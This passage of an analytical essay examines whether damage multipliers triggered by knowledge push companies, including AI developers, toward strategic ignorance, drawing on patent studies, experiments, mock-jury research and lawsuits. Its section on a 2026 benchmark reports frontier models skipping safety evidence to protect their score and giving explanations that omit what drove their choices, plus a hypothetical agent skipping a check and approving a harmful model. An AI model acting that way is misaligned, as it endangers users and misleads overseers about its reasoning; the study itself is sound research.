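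Much of that increase came from juries deciding more of the cases. Before *Halo*, judges decided 59% of the cases, many of them before trial, and found willfulness only 8% of the time, while juries found it 79% of the time. After *Halo*, judges disposed of far fewer claims before trial, and juries decided 65% of the cases. If judges and juries had each kept to their earlier rates, this shift alone would have raised the overall rate to about 54%, accounting for roughly three-fifths of the increase. A developer might therefore have more to fear from a statute that sends the question of willfulness to a jury than from one that slightly lowers the threshold for it.

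### How much courts add

Chien, Contreras and colleagues report in *Enhanced Damages, Litigation Cost Recovery, and Interest* that judges who had a finding of willfulness before them increased damages in over 80% of cases before *Seagate* and in 55% after it.

The decline came from cases in which a jury had found willfulness. According to 271 Patent Blog's *Empirical Study on Willfulness Post-Seagate* (2011), an early draft of Seaman's study showed that judges increased damages after 81.1% of jury findings of willfulness before *Seagate* and 47.6% afterward. Judges continued to increase damages after more than 85% of their own findings. Moore had found a similar gap between jury and judge findings in the earlier period and thought that judges might be acting as a check on juries.

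| Study | Period | Willfulness found | Damages increased after a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 1983–2000 | 67.7% of jury trials, 52.6% of trials before a judge | 60.6% after a jury's finding, 91.9% after a judge's |
| Seaman | 2004–2007, before *Seagate* | 48.2% | Over 80% |
| Seaman | 2007–2010, after *Seagate* | 37.2% | 55% |
| Sandrik | 2010–2016, before *Halo* | 37% | 64% over both of Sandrik's periods |
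| Sandrik | 2016–2020, after *Halo* | 65% | 64% over both of Sandrik's periods |

Trebling is unusual. Seaman and Rantanen (2015), in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Intellectual Property Professors in Support of Neither Party*, cite Moore's finding that judges trebled damages in 35% of the cases in which they increased them. In Seaman's study, more than 70% of the increased awards were for double damages or less, and the average was 2.07 times the original sum. In Sandrik's study, judges ruled on whether to increase damages in 110 cases, increased them in 70 and trebled them in 16. Smaller increases can still be expensive. Seaman's examples include an extra $21 million against Ford and an extra $40 million against Microsoft.

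Sandrik also reports that judges became slightly more likely to increase damages after *Halo*, with the rate rising from 60.3% to 69.0%. But the underlying counts are inconsistent, because they include 68 rulings on enhancement before *Halo* and only 53 findings of willfulness in the same period. The counts would be consistent if the table's two rows had been accidentally swapped, in which case the rate fell. A change of that size in either direction would not be statistically significant, so the safest reading is that *Halo* led to more findings of willfulness but had no clear effect on whether judges then increased damages. Mayer Brown's *7 key takeaways for litigating willful patent infringement* (2022) reports that willfulness findings remained fairly stable after *SRI v. Cisco* in 2021, while enhanced damages declined.

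These figures allow a rough check on the model of the developer's choice, in which knowing about a hazard doubled expected damages. If courts find willfulness 65% of the time, increase damages after 64% of those findings, and award 2.07 times the original sum when they do, the average multiple is about 1.44 instead of 2. A developer that knows of the hazard would then expect to pay about $577 million if it released the AI model unchanged, so it would still prefer the $500 million fix. A developer that had only the partial fix would expect to pay about $92 million if it tested and mitigated and $80 million if it did not test, so it would still not test. A developer with a failed test in its files would probably do worse in court than the average defendant, which would strengthen both the incentive to fix a known hazard and the incentive not to test.

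The size of the increase has little to do with the economists' 1/p rule. Judges consider whether the infringer tried to conceal the infringement, but Chien and colleagues point out that this is one factor among many. Nobody tries to estimate the chance that the infringement would have gone undetected, so a company that was certain to be caught can owe more than one that nearly escaped detection.

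The odds also seem to vary by court. In the Eastern District of Texas, courts found willfulness in 53.8% of Sandrik's cases and increased damages after 77.8% of those findings. The figures for Delaware were 31.9% and 27.3%. Multiplied together, these rates suggest that a defendant whose case reached a decision had about a 42% chance of paying more than compensation in the Texas court and a 9% chance in Delaware. The samples are small, with 39 decisions in one court and 47 in the other, and Sandrik warns against drawing firm conclusions. Still, the difference weakens the argument that a statutory multiple lets a company calculate its exposure beforehand, because the company knows the maximum but has to guess how likely it is to pay more than compensation.

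### What settlements hide

These studies cover a small and unusual part of patent litigation. In 1999 and 2000, plaintiffs alleged willfulness in 92.3% of their original complaints, but courts decided the question in 2.1% of the cases that ended in those years. Seaman's 309 decisions were about 1.9% of the suits filed in his period. Most patent suits settle, partly because litigating one to the end can take so long. Halo sued Pulse in 2007 and won $1.5 million in 2013, but the two companies were still before the Federal Circuit in February 2025, according to IP Update's *Enhanced Damages*.

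Cases that settle probably differ from those that don't. A company whose emails show that it copied a rival has a strong reason to settle before a jury reads them, and a patent owner with no evidence of knowledge may drop the allegation. The cases that remain are often ones that both sides thought they could win. A new legal test also changes which cases settle. Sandrik suggests that after *Halo*, some defendants with strong evidence against them may have settled, which would hide part of the decision's effect. So a 65% rate of willfulness findings does not mean that 65% of infringers acted willfully, or that a company with a damaging document has a 65% chance of losing.

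Counts of judgments also leave out what companies pay in settlements because of the threat of trebling. Sandrik puts the median patent award at around $10 million. If a defendant expects to lose that amount and has a one-in-five chance of trebling, its expected judgment is $14 million. If it settles for $14 million, the multiplier has cost it $4 million without any court finding willfulness. That $4 million is part of the deterrent, but none of the studies include it.

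Court decisions don't cover companies that avoided infringement, and this is their greatest limitation as evidence. Some companies search for patents, then buy a license or redesign the product, and never become defendants. The rate of willfulness findings would be low if the multiplier deterred nearly all deliberate copying, because most of the allegations that reached court would be weak. The rate could also be low if the multiplier deterred nobody and willfulness was hard to prove. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need evidence of what companies do before anyone sues them.

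### Whether engineers avoid patents

In 2003, Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri argued in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* that treble damages for willful infringement encouraged companies to avoid learning about patents. Stanford Law School quotes them as saying that "from the perspective of a potential infringer, ignorance is bliss." They thought the rule was meant to deter unscrupulous copyists, but it also gave lawyers good reason to keep patents away from engineers.

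Patent law's former duty to investigate began only when a company had actual notice of a patent. An engineer who read one could expose the company to treble damages and the cost of a formal legal opinion, so the duty probably encouraged companies to stay ignorant of patents. An AI statute could repeat this mistake if it required developers to investigate a hazard only after their own tests had revealed a problem.

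There is plenty of testimony that companies acted on this reasoning. Sandrik quotes a 2009 letter in which the head of a computer industry association told the World Intellectual Property Organization that in-house lawyers had "routinely discouraged, if not forbidden" the reading of patents. But industry groups had an interest in weakening the rule, and such testimony does not show how many engineers were told not to read patents or how many complied.

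The claim that 37% of electronics and software researchers had received this instruction comes from a survey that Lisa Larrimore Ouellette of Stanford Law School published in 2017. According to Chien and colleagues, she surveyed 832 corresponding authors, the people journals list as contacts for scientific articles. The 37% figure applies only to industry researchers in electronics and software, the highest rate of any sector. Among all respondents, 9% of those who read patents and 4% of those who didn't reported receiving such an instruction.

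The 9% and 4% figures are more surprising. Most respondents said they sometimes read patents, so these figures imply that at least about two-thirds of the people told not to read patents read them anyway. The instruction may still have led them to read fewer. But it can't be the main reason some respondents read none, because 96% of those respondents had never received it.

The survey also leaves out most of the engineers Lemley and Tangri had in mind, because it reached only people who publish scientific articles and many industrial engineers never do. A company that lets its staff publish may be more relaxed about patents than one that keeps its research secret, so the true rate in electronics and software could be higher than 37%. A separate survey of corporate legal staff, which Stanford Law School also mentions, found that companies often do not search for patents before starting to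 develop a product.

Fear of treble damages is only one possible reason for not searching patents. In IPWatchdog (2013), Ouellette wrote that patent scholars usually gave two reasons why researchers ignore patents: they fear liability, and they believe patents are confusing legal documents with little technical value. In her earlier survey of 211 nanotechnology researchers, 64% had read patents, so many scientists evidently thought patents were worth reading.

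How much a researcher learns from a patent depends heavily on the field. Chien and colleagues cite a survey of inventors in the United States, Europe and Asia, who reported that patent information had saved them an average of 36 hours per invention in organic chemistry but only one hour in digital communication. Searching is also much harder in some fields, such as software. They cite an estimate that about 24 billion new pairings of a software patent with a company that might infringe it arise every year, and that checking them all would take more hours than every patent lawyer in the country could bill.

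In digital communication, an engineer who reads a patent gains about an hour and creates some risk of treble damages, so a lawyer would understandably advise against it. In chemistry the benefit is much greater, and researchers treat patents as an important part of the scientific literature even though the same damages rule applies to them. The model of the developer's choice predicts this pattern for people who have other reasons to look. The surveys cannot prove that the penalty causes the difference, since searching is expensive and yields little in software, which might keep engineers away from patents even if damages were never multiplied.

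Comparing countries could help to separate these explanations. Japan does not allow punitive damages, and courts in continental Europe rarely award anything like them. If software engineers there avoid reading patents as often as Americans do, treble damages are probably not the main cause.

### Whether ignorance pays

Sandrik argues that companies are wrong to think they benefit from ignoring patents. She points out that enhanced damages are rare and that a company can infringe a patent, and owe compensation, without knowing about it. Knowing about patents can help a company find partners and avoid infringing patents or repeating others' work. Judges are also becoming less tolerant of deliberate ignorance. In *Metso Minerals v. Powerscreen* (2011), a court held that the defendants' "ostrich-like, head-in-the-sand behavior" outweighed any sincere belief that they were not infringing.

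Her data show what judges said when they ruled on enhancement. They increased damages in all 20 cases in which they found that the defendant wanted to harm the patent owner, in 49 of the 56 that involved copying, and in 24 of the 25 in which the defendant had misbehaved during the lawsuit. They refused to increase damages in 22 of the 25 cases with a legitimate defense and in all six in which they accepted that the defendant had acted in good faith. In one of those six, a company had given its chemists a patent and asked them to "look for the holes", meaning areas that others had overlooked. In another, a company had obtained 70 pages of legal opinions before trial, and the judge did not increase damages even though the jury had found willful infringement.

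A company that reads patents and responds sensibly can therefore do well in court. The same may be true of a developer that tests its models, reduces the hazards it finds and keeps good records. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, partly because there are only six cases. Even if judges spared only four out of five defendants who acted in good faith, they would spare six in a row about a quarter of the time. The factors also come from opinions in which judges were explaining their decisions, and a judge is likely to emphasize whatever supports the decision, such as copying when increasing the damages or good faith when declining to.

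A more serious problem is that companies that succeed by staying ignorant rarely appear in Sandrik's sample. Patent owners must usually allege that the defendant knew of the patent before the lawsuit, and Sandrik acknowledges that judges now routinely dismiss willfulness claims that lack this allegation. She left out decisions on motions to dismiss, which would have added 226 cases to her 260, for two good reasons: a dismissal often doesn't settle whether the defendant acted willfully, and the pleading rules changed during the period. But this excludes many of the defendants for whom ignorance worked best. Sandrik also concedes that a company that ignores patents can leave a patent owner without solid early proof of knowledge. Her evidence shows that reading patents is usually safe for a company that behaves well afterward, but not that it is safer than leaving them unread.

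A dispute between Apple and Samsung shows how ignorance of a patent can protect a company from increased damages. Samsung knowingly copied the iPhone's slide-to-unlock feature but did not know of the relevant patent until Apple sued. In 2017 a federal judge in California held that Samsung's conduct before the lawsuit was not willful, because willfulness required knowledge of the patent. Samsung kept selling the product after the suit, and the judge upheld the jury's finding of willfulness for that later period and increased the damages by 30%.

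Investigating did not reliably help defendants either, at least under *Seagate*. In the draft of Seaman's study, courts found willfulness in 13 of the 30 cases (43%) in which the defendant offered a lawyer's opinion that it was not liable, and in 47 of the 106 (44%) in which it did not. A substantial legal defense protected defendants much better, since courts found willfulness in only 5 of the 40 cases in which the defendant had one. Companies with weak cases may have been more likely to buy opinions, which would hide some of the opinions' benefit. Even so, a manager who saw those results would have had little reason to pay for an investigation.

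Karshtedt would change the rule so that a reckless failure to search for patents could count as willful. He describes the law after *Halo* as "actual knowledge or bust" and thinks it pays too much attention to moral blame, since courts and scholars usually justify patent law on economic grounds. In the model, his proposal would raise q0, the chance that a court multiplies damages against a company that did not search. That is the most direct way to remove the reward for ignorance, and courts would punish only companies that ignored a serious and obvious risk, not every company that missed a patent.

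The proposal is harder to apply in some industries than in others. A drug company can reasonably check who owns the patents on a molecule before spending years developing it. A software company whose product has thousands of features cannot check everything, and a court would have to decide which omissions were reckless. If judges were too strict, companies would pay for many useless searches. AI developers are in a better position than software companies because they can first test for the hazards that would do the most harm and those that users or other developers have already reported.

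### Accident rates and punitive damages

Patent studies cannot show whether extra damages prevent injuries. In 1998, the economist W. Kip Viscusi studied that question by comparing accident and environmental outcomes in states that allowed punitive damages with those in states that did not. If the threat of punitive damages made companies more careful, the states that allowed them should have had fewer accidents and less pollution, other things being equal. Viscusi found no sign of a deterrent effect.

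The legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg and other critics replied that the study had too little statistical power to detect an effect and that its design was unsuited to the question. Low power is a problem for any comparison of this kind because so few states do not allow punitive damages. Suppose that five states do not allow them and 45 do, and that accident rates vary among states by about 20% of the average for unrelated reasons such as climate, roads and industry. The two groups' rates would have to differ by more than 18% before a standard statistical test could distinguish the gap from chance. A study like this would usually miss the effect if punitive damages prevented one accident in twenty, even though that would be a considerable benefit. Controlling for the other causes of accidents would help, but only as far as researchers could measure them.

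Comparing states also works poorly for products sold nationwide. A carmaker typically designs one car for the whole country and considers the lawsuits it might face in every state. Customers in states without punitive damages, such as Nebraska, then benefit from precautions that other states' laws encouraged, so accident rates would be similar in both groups even if the deterrent were strong. Frontier developers are an extreme example, since they usually release the same AI model everywhere on the same day. State comparisons are more informative about local activities, such as running a factory or a hospital.

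A better design would follow states before and after they introduced or removed limits on punitive damages. Comparing each state with itself would remove the effects of climate and other permanent differences between states. It would not solve the problem of products sold nationally, and states that limit punitive damages often change other parts of their liability law at the same time.

Punitive damages also differ from a multiplier triggered by knowledge, and some states have one without the other. Massachusetts, for example, generally bars punitive damages, but its chapter 93A multiplies damages for knowing violations and is the existing rule closest to the one proposed for AI. A study that classified Massachusetts as a state without extra damages would overlook that rule.

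Viscusi's result is therefore weak evidence that a multiplier would fail. It is still a problem for supporters who treat deterrence as obvious, because a comparison of states would have had a fair chance of showing a very large fall in local accidents if punitive damages had caused one.

### How AI hazards differ from patents

Avoiding knowledge is likely to do more damage in AI than in patent law. If a company's engineers never read a patent, it is still public, and its owner can send the company a letter about it. An AI hazard is often unknown to everyone until the developer tests for it. If the developer does not test, nobody may learn of the hazard until users are hurt.

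The harm from patent infringement is also easier to compensate. A company that infringes by accident can usually repair the damage later by paying the license fee it should have paid at the start. Money is a poor substitute for a patient's health, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe. Patent law can therefore tolerate some ignorance, but that reasoning does not extend to serious physical injuries.

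Treble damages in patent law mainly target deliberate copying, which also has no close equivalent in AI. A company has to look at an invention to copy it deliberately, so the worst infringers usually have some knowledge that a court can punish. In the draft of Seaman's study, courts found willfulness in 62.7% of the cases with evidence of copying and in 29.9% of those without it. An AI developer, however, can release a very dangerous model without ever looking for the danger. Its conduct may be worse than that of a developer that found and reduced a smaller hazard, but a plaintiff could prove more knowledge against the second developer.

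Other differences favor the multiplier. A software engineer loses very little by not reading patents, but a developer that stopped evaluating its models would not know whether they worked. Chemists may be a better guide to AI developers than software engineers are, because they learn a great deal from patents and keep reading them. But the comparison with chemists holds only for tests that also improve the product. A developer that skipped testing whether a model would help a stranger make a poison would lose as little as a software engineer who doesn't read patents.

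## What experiments show about avoiding knowledge and punishing it

Surveys could not show whether fear of treble damages keeps engineers from reading patents, because searching for patents is also slow and often unrewarding. In experiments, researchers can make information free and see who still declines it, or describe the same accident to different people and change only what the company did beforehand. Because these experiments use small sums and imaginary lawsuits, they are better evidence of how people judge ignorance than of how much a developer would spend on safety.

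### Choosing not to know

In a typical experiment, one participant, the decider, chooses between option X, which pays the decider 8 euros, and option Y, which pays 5. One option also pays a second participant 5 euros and the other pays that person 2, but the decider doesn't know which is which. The decider can find out for free, but may then learn that X leaves the other person with only 2 euros, and must either give up 3 euros to help or knowingly make the selfish choice. A decider who doesn't look can take the 8 euros and hope that X is also better for the other person.

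The design comes from Kuang, Dana and Weber's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), which found that people were significantly less generous when they could leave the consequences uncertain. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind version that also controlled for other explanations.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments on whether people avoid learning how their choices affect others. Forty percent of participants avoided this information when they could easily have had it. The share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically (39% versus 55% in Vu's summary). The evidence fits the idea that people use ignorance as an excuse to act selfishly while still thinking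 well of themselves.

The basic game has no penalty for knowing, so it shows that some people avoid awkward facts even when the law gives them no reason to. A damages multiplier triggered by knowledge would add a financial reason. However, 60% of participants looked at the facts.

These percentages do not carry over to companies. A safety test costs money, and a bad result can delay a product for months, whereas the decider in the game risks 3 euros. A company's decision also passes through many people, any of whom might insist on the test or block it. The experiments are more useful as a description of a company's managers, who have a self-image to protect, as the company itself does not. Many of the people who avoided the information would have been generous if they had received it. The equivalent at an AI developer is a manager who would postpone a launch if a safety test failed, and therefore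 prefers not to order the test.

In 2014 General Motors paid a $35 million fine for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that had caused thirteen documented deaths. The company had told its officials to avoid words such as "defect". At safety meetings, everyone would agree to a plan that nobody expected to carry out, a habit known as the "GM nod". Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, blames this culture on earlier court cases. In the 1970s and 1980s the big American carmakers had studied the costs and benefits of safety features in detail, and juries had punished them for it.

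Viscusi's explanation is plausible but hard to test with one company. It would be more convincing if Ford and Chrysler, which lost similar cases, had developed the same habits. People also avoid unwelcome subjects at work for reasons unrelated to juries.

### Punishing people who did not look

In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) added a third person to the game, who saw what the decider had done and could punish it. When the outcome was unfair, third parties punished deciders less if they had not looked than if they had looked and gone ahead anyway. But third parties still treated not looking as a fault, and when the outcome turned out to be fair, they punished deciders more if they had not looked than if they had.

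Tort law can reproduce only the lenient half of this pattern. If a developer skips a test and its AI model turns out to be safe, nobody is hurt, so nobody can sue. The developer pays damages only when the untested model causes harm, which is the case in which ignorance reduced punishment in the experiment. A fine for failing to test could apply in both cases.

Third parties in this experiment chose the punishment themselves, so it shows how people want to treat ignorance but not how a fixed damages rule would change precaution. To study that, researchers would need participants to act as companies and decide whether to pay for a test and then whether to pay for a repair. One group would owe ordinary damages for any harm, a second would always owe triple, and a third would owe triple only if a test had revealed the hazard.

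The figures from the model of the developer's choice give clear predictions for such an experiment. Participants with the cheap partial fix should test under ordinary damages and under automatic trebling, but not when only those who tested owe triple damages. Participants with the expensive full fix should test only under automatic trebling. Researchers could then limit what participants can pay and see whether these differences shrink. They would have trouble making the losses large, because they can seldom take more from participants than they gave them at the start, which makes every company in the laboratory close to judgment-proof.

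### How mock jurors treat a company that studied a risk

Real companies have faced large damage awards after studying a hazard. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) describes *Jimenez v. Chrysler*, in which a six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. A better latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Chrysler had analyzed the problem and coldly decided to leave it, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages.

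Viscusi surveyed 489 people eligible for jury service to find out whether the analysis itself provokes jurors. They read about a carmaker whose electrical system had caused fatal fires. A safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life. The courts had already awarded a victim's family $800,000 in compensation. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision, and each person then said whether to add punitive damages and how much. Viscusi later ran a second study with 206 people.

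| What the company did before rejecting the safer design | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, the sum courts awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company did not use (second study) | 89% | $3 million |
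| Analysis, with an account of the safety improvements that similar studies had produced (second study) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the regulator's higher value for a life, $3 million, took safety more seriously than the one that used court awards, but the median award against it was almost three times as large. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million figure served as an anchor that jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company care more.

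In the first study, the analysis changed how much people awarded but not how many wanted punishment. This matters for a statutory multiplier because the statute limits the amount. Treble damages on $800,000 would add at most $1.6 million. Under that limit, the gap between the median award without an analysis and the median with the regulator's figure would shrink from $9 million to $600,000. A company worried about jurors' anger at its safety studies would therefore have less to fear from a multiplier than from ordinary punitive damages.

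The 85% figure is also encouraging for supporters of a multiplier because it is far above the rate of roughly one in five at which developers in the economic model begin to test. But participants read that the company that did no analysis "thought there might be some risk" and did not expect it to be significant. The study therefore compares companies that did and did not weigh a suspected risk, and it did not include a company that had never thought of the hazard.

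Real juries are also much less severe. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) cites a study of verdicts in 74 counties from 1988 to 1990, in which plaintiffs received punitive damages in 8.6% of the product liability cases they won. Many of those cases presumably involved no evidence that the company suspected anything, so the rate for a developer that suspected a danger but didn't test for it could be between 8.6% and 85%.

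### Doubts about the jury studies

Viscusi's finding that an analysis increases the award is weaker than it first appears. Feigenson points out that it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to enormous awards, was about one and a half times as high when the company had done an analysis. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. ExxonMobil also partly funded the research, though Feigenson declined to hold this against it.

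Feigenson offers another explanation for the anger. A car company, burn deaths and a cost-benefit analysis would remind many Americans of the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for fuel tank fires and for Ford's calculation that a repair was not worth its cost. Some participants may therefore have been punishing Ford rather than the company in the experiment. People have no such association with an AI developer's failed evaluation, although a few famous lawsuits could create one.

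MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts that the effect may be real but doubts that it is simply an error. Viscusi attributes it partly to hindsight, since jurors compare a small saving per vehicle with a person they know has died. MacCoun replies that every participant knew about the death, whichever version they read, so hindsight cannot easily explain why the versions produced different awards. He thinks some jurors may just reject trading lives for money, in which case a better economic analysis in the company's files would not persuade them.

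Some evidence suggests that jurors give companies credit for careful analysis. When the company explained that its studies had led to stronger doors and other improvements, support for punitive damages was 76%, the lowest in either study. The geometric mean award was $2.1 million, compared with $3.0 million for a company that had done no analysis. With only about a hundred people in each group, the difference between 76% and 85% could easily be due to chance. These results are too weak for a developer's lawyers to rely on, though the developer could reasonably hope that a good safety record would help it in court.

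Viscusi proposes limiting how plaintiffs can use a company's risk analysis in court. If the analysis followed the government's methods and found that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in its defense, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. This would make it less legally risky for companies to study hazards. Applied to AI, it could also deprive injured users of the best evidence that a developer knew the risks of what it was releasing, and it would rely on the developer's own estimate of how many people a hazard would hurt.

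The participants in Viscusi's studies also answered alone, while real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. Other experiments suggest that deliberation makes awards larger. Feigenson reviews one in which more than 3,000 people formed over 500 mock juries of six. Among the juries that awarded money, 83% chose more than their median member had wanted beforehand, and 27% chose at least as much as their most severe member had wanted. A statutory multiple would again limit much of this effect.

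Jurors could still misapply the test for trebling damages. In another experiment, mock juries considered four real cases in which courts had ultimately ruled out punitive damages, and 58% of the juries awarded them anyway. Juries that paid less attention to the judge's instructions were more likely to award them. This supports Seaman's suspicion, drawn from patent verdicts, that some jurors do not distinguish recklessness from carelessness. Feigenson thinks the experiment holds jurors to a harsh standard, because in two of the four cases the trial judge had also favored punitive damages.

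Judges seem more restrained than jurors. In one set of scenarios, an airline declined to make a $2,000 repair that would have prevented an expected loss of $1,500. By an economist's standard the airline was not even negligent, but 84% of the mock jurors favored punitive damages, compared with about 30% of roughly 90 judges. The judges were far from consistent in applying that standard, though. When a scenario described an accident that had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, but did happen and killed 290 people, 69% of them favored punishment.

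These results matter for a developer that has made its AI model as safe as it reasonably can and releases it knowing that a small hazard remains. If the hazard later kills many people, even a judge may want to punish the decision to release the model. The developer would then face the partial-fix problem from the economic model, and might be better off not testing.

Judges and jurors are unlikely to apply the economists' 1/p rule on their own. Mock jurors did not increase their awards when the company was more likely to escape detection. If anything, they awarded slightly more when detection was likely. Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors were also unwilling or unable to follow model instructions for setting punitive damages. A legislature that wants damages to reflect the chance of escaping liability would have to put the multiple in the statute.

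### AI models that decide whether to look

Companies can now assign release checks to AI models, so it matters whether the models look for evidence of problems. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested four models. In one scenario, the model plays a clinical director deciding whether to deploy an emergency triage assistant. It can request a validation report first or deploy immediately. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. Tafveez varied the price of the report, the likelihood and severity of a problem, and the prompt's description of the evidence, producing 900 situations across five fields. Each model faced every situation five times.

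When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 requested it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. The severity of the possible problem had a large effect, with o3 looking in 15% of runs when it was negligible and 89% when it was serious. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed no model's rate by more than 21 percentage points.

This is odd because the models nearly always justified their choices by weighing gains against losses. If every undetected problem caused a failure, looking would be worth 150 points multiplied by the chance of a problem, or 15 points at a 10% chance and 105 points at 70%. The probability should therefore have strongly affected the choices of a model trying to maximize its score.

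Tafveez then used 50 selected scenarios to separate the price of looking from the consequences of finding something. The table shows how often each model looked.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking is free and creates no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking costs 60 points and creates no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Looking is free, but the model must fix what it finds, which may delay or cancel the project | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

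Every model looked less often when looking was expensive, but the duty to fix problems deterred mainly o3. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the warning about delay or cancellation, o3's rate of looking recovered to 86%. When looking was expensive, adding the duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 more likely to look, perhaps because the review then seemed like a required procedure.

Tafveez concludes that the models mostly avoid effort and threats to their score, not knowledge as such. None of their explanations for skipping the report was labeled strategic ignorance, which required a model to treat not knowing as an advantage. But models' explanations are unreliable. In selected borderline cases, describing scattered records as a possible report changed 48% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and the models' explanations often didn't mention the change.

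The distinction between avoiding knowledge and protecting the payoff also matters less for damages than for psychology. The developer in the economic model skips the test because a bad result would be expensive, not because it dislikes knowledge, and o3 behaved the same way when a finding might cancel the project. The benchmark did not test a knowledge-triggered multiplier, since the penalty for a failed launch was 150 points whether or not the model had looked. A simple way to add one would be to raise the penalty to 450 points for models that had seen the problem.

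Newer models have since replaced all four, and the prompts explicitly told the models that they could look, which instructions in real work often don't do. Still, the results suggest how a company could end up ignorant of a hazard without any employee choosing to be. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to meet a launch date and charges each safety check against its budget. The agent skips an expensive check and approves an AI model that later injures someone. If nobody at the company believed that a hazard was probable or took deliberate steps to avoid confirming one, this would probably not be willful blindness under *Global-Tech*. A plaintiff would have to argue that the manager's instructions were reckless.

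The company could avoid much of this problem by requiring safety checks before each release and paying for them from a separate budget. In the experiments, every model looked every time when looking was free and had no consequences. If the checks were optional, a court would see from the agent's instructions that the company had given it a reason to skip them.

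## What lawsuits against AI developers show so far

Experiments use small stakes, but frontier developers now face lawsuits worth billions of dollars. One suit, over copied books, settled for $1.5 billion, partly because a statute raises damages for willful violations. The suits over injuries and security failures are at an earlier stage, and the states that brought some of them mainly seek court orders and penalties per violation.

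### Anthropic's pirated books

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training AI on copyrighted books was lawful. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites, and he ruled that it had no right to use them to build a permanent library. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages, "including for willfulness".

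Anthropic settled that September, before the trial. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the agreement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. The table compares this with what a jury could have awarded under the copyright statute.

| Basis | Per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
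| Settlement | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum if willful | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |

The settlement was about 2% of the willful maximum and four times the ordinary minimum. Even a slight risk of the maximum could justify settling for that amount. A company with a 98.4% chance of owing the minimum and a 1.6% chance of owing the willful maximum would expect to lose about $1.5 billion, roughly the size of the settlement. Anthropic probably could not have paid the maximum, because it had just raised $13 billion from investors and, according to Fortune's later account of its finances, took in only about $1.4 billion that quarter.

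Willfulness was only one source of this pressure, because the maximum without it was already almost ten times the settlement. Most of the exposure came from applying a fixed sum to each of a very large number of books. If each author had lost one $20 sale, the losses would have totaled under $10 million, and treble damages about $29 million. A license to train on the books would have cost more, but Alsup had held that Anthropic did not need one. *Bartz* is therefore good evidence that statutory damages can threaten a frontier developer, but much weaker evidence that treble damages would.

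A different judge gave final approval in July 2026, rejecting arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). By then, authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books.

Anthropic had changed how it acquired books well before it settled. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to find another source. It then bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup held to be lawful. This began about six months before the authors sued, so the threat of copyright liability seems to have changed the company's behavior without a lawsuit. But Anthropic kept the pirated files and agreed to destroy them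 only in the settlement.

Other developers were also paying for text before the *Bartz* settlement. OpenAI licensed News Corp's journalism in May 2024, and Microsoft made a deal for some of HarperCollins's books later that year. The settlement cannot have caused these agreements, though the general legal risk may have.

In *Bartz*, Anthropic could hardly have avoided knowing that it was downloading pirated books, because the downloads left records and the people making them knew where the files came from. The company could also have stopped at a predictable price by buying the books. By contrast, a developer that is unsure whether its model gives dangerous medical advice has to pay for a test to find out, and may then find a problem it cannot completely fix. *Bartz* therefore supports the prediction that liability makes companies deal with violations they know about, but it could not have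 tested the prediction that they will avoid looking for hazards.

### Suits over self-harm and violence

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that the company was negligent. They want compensation, punitive damages and changes to the chatbot.

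The parents' evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger comes partly from their son's conversations with ChatGPT. They say that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company never intervened. They also say that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used. In an amended complaint, they added that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the model's instructions on suicide, and they changed their accusation from recklessness to intentional misconduct. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use.

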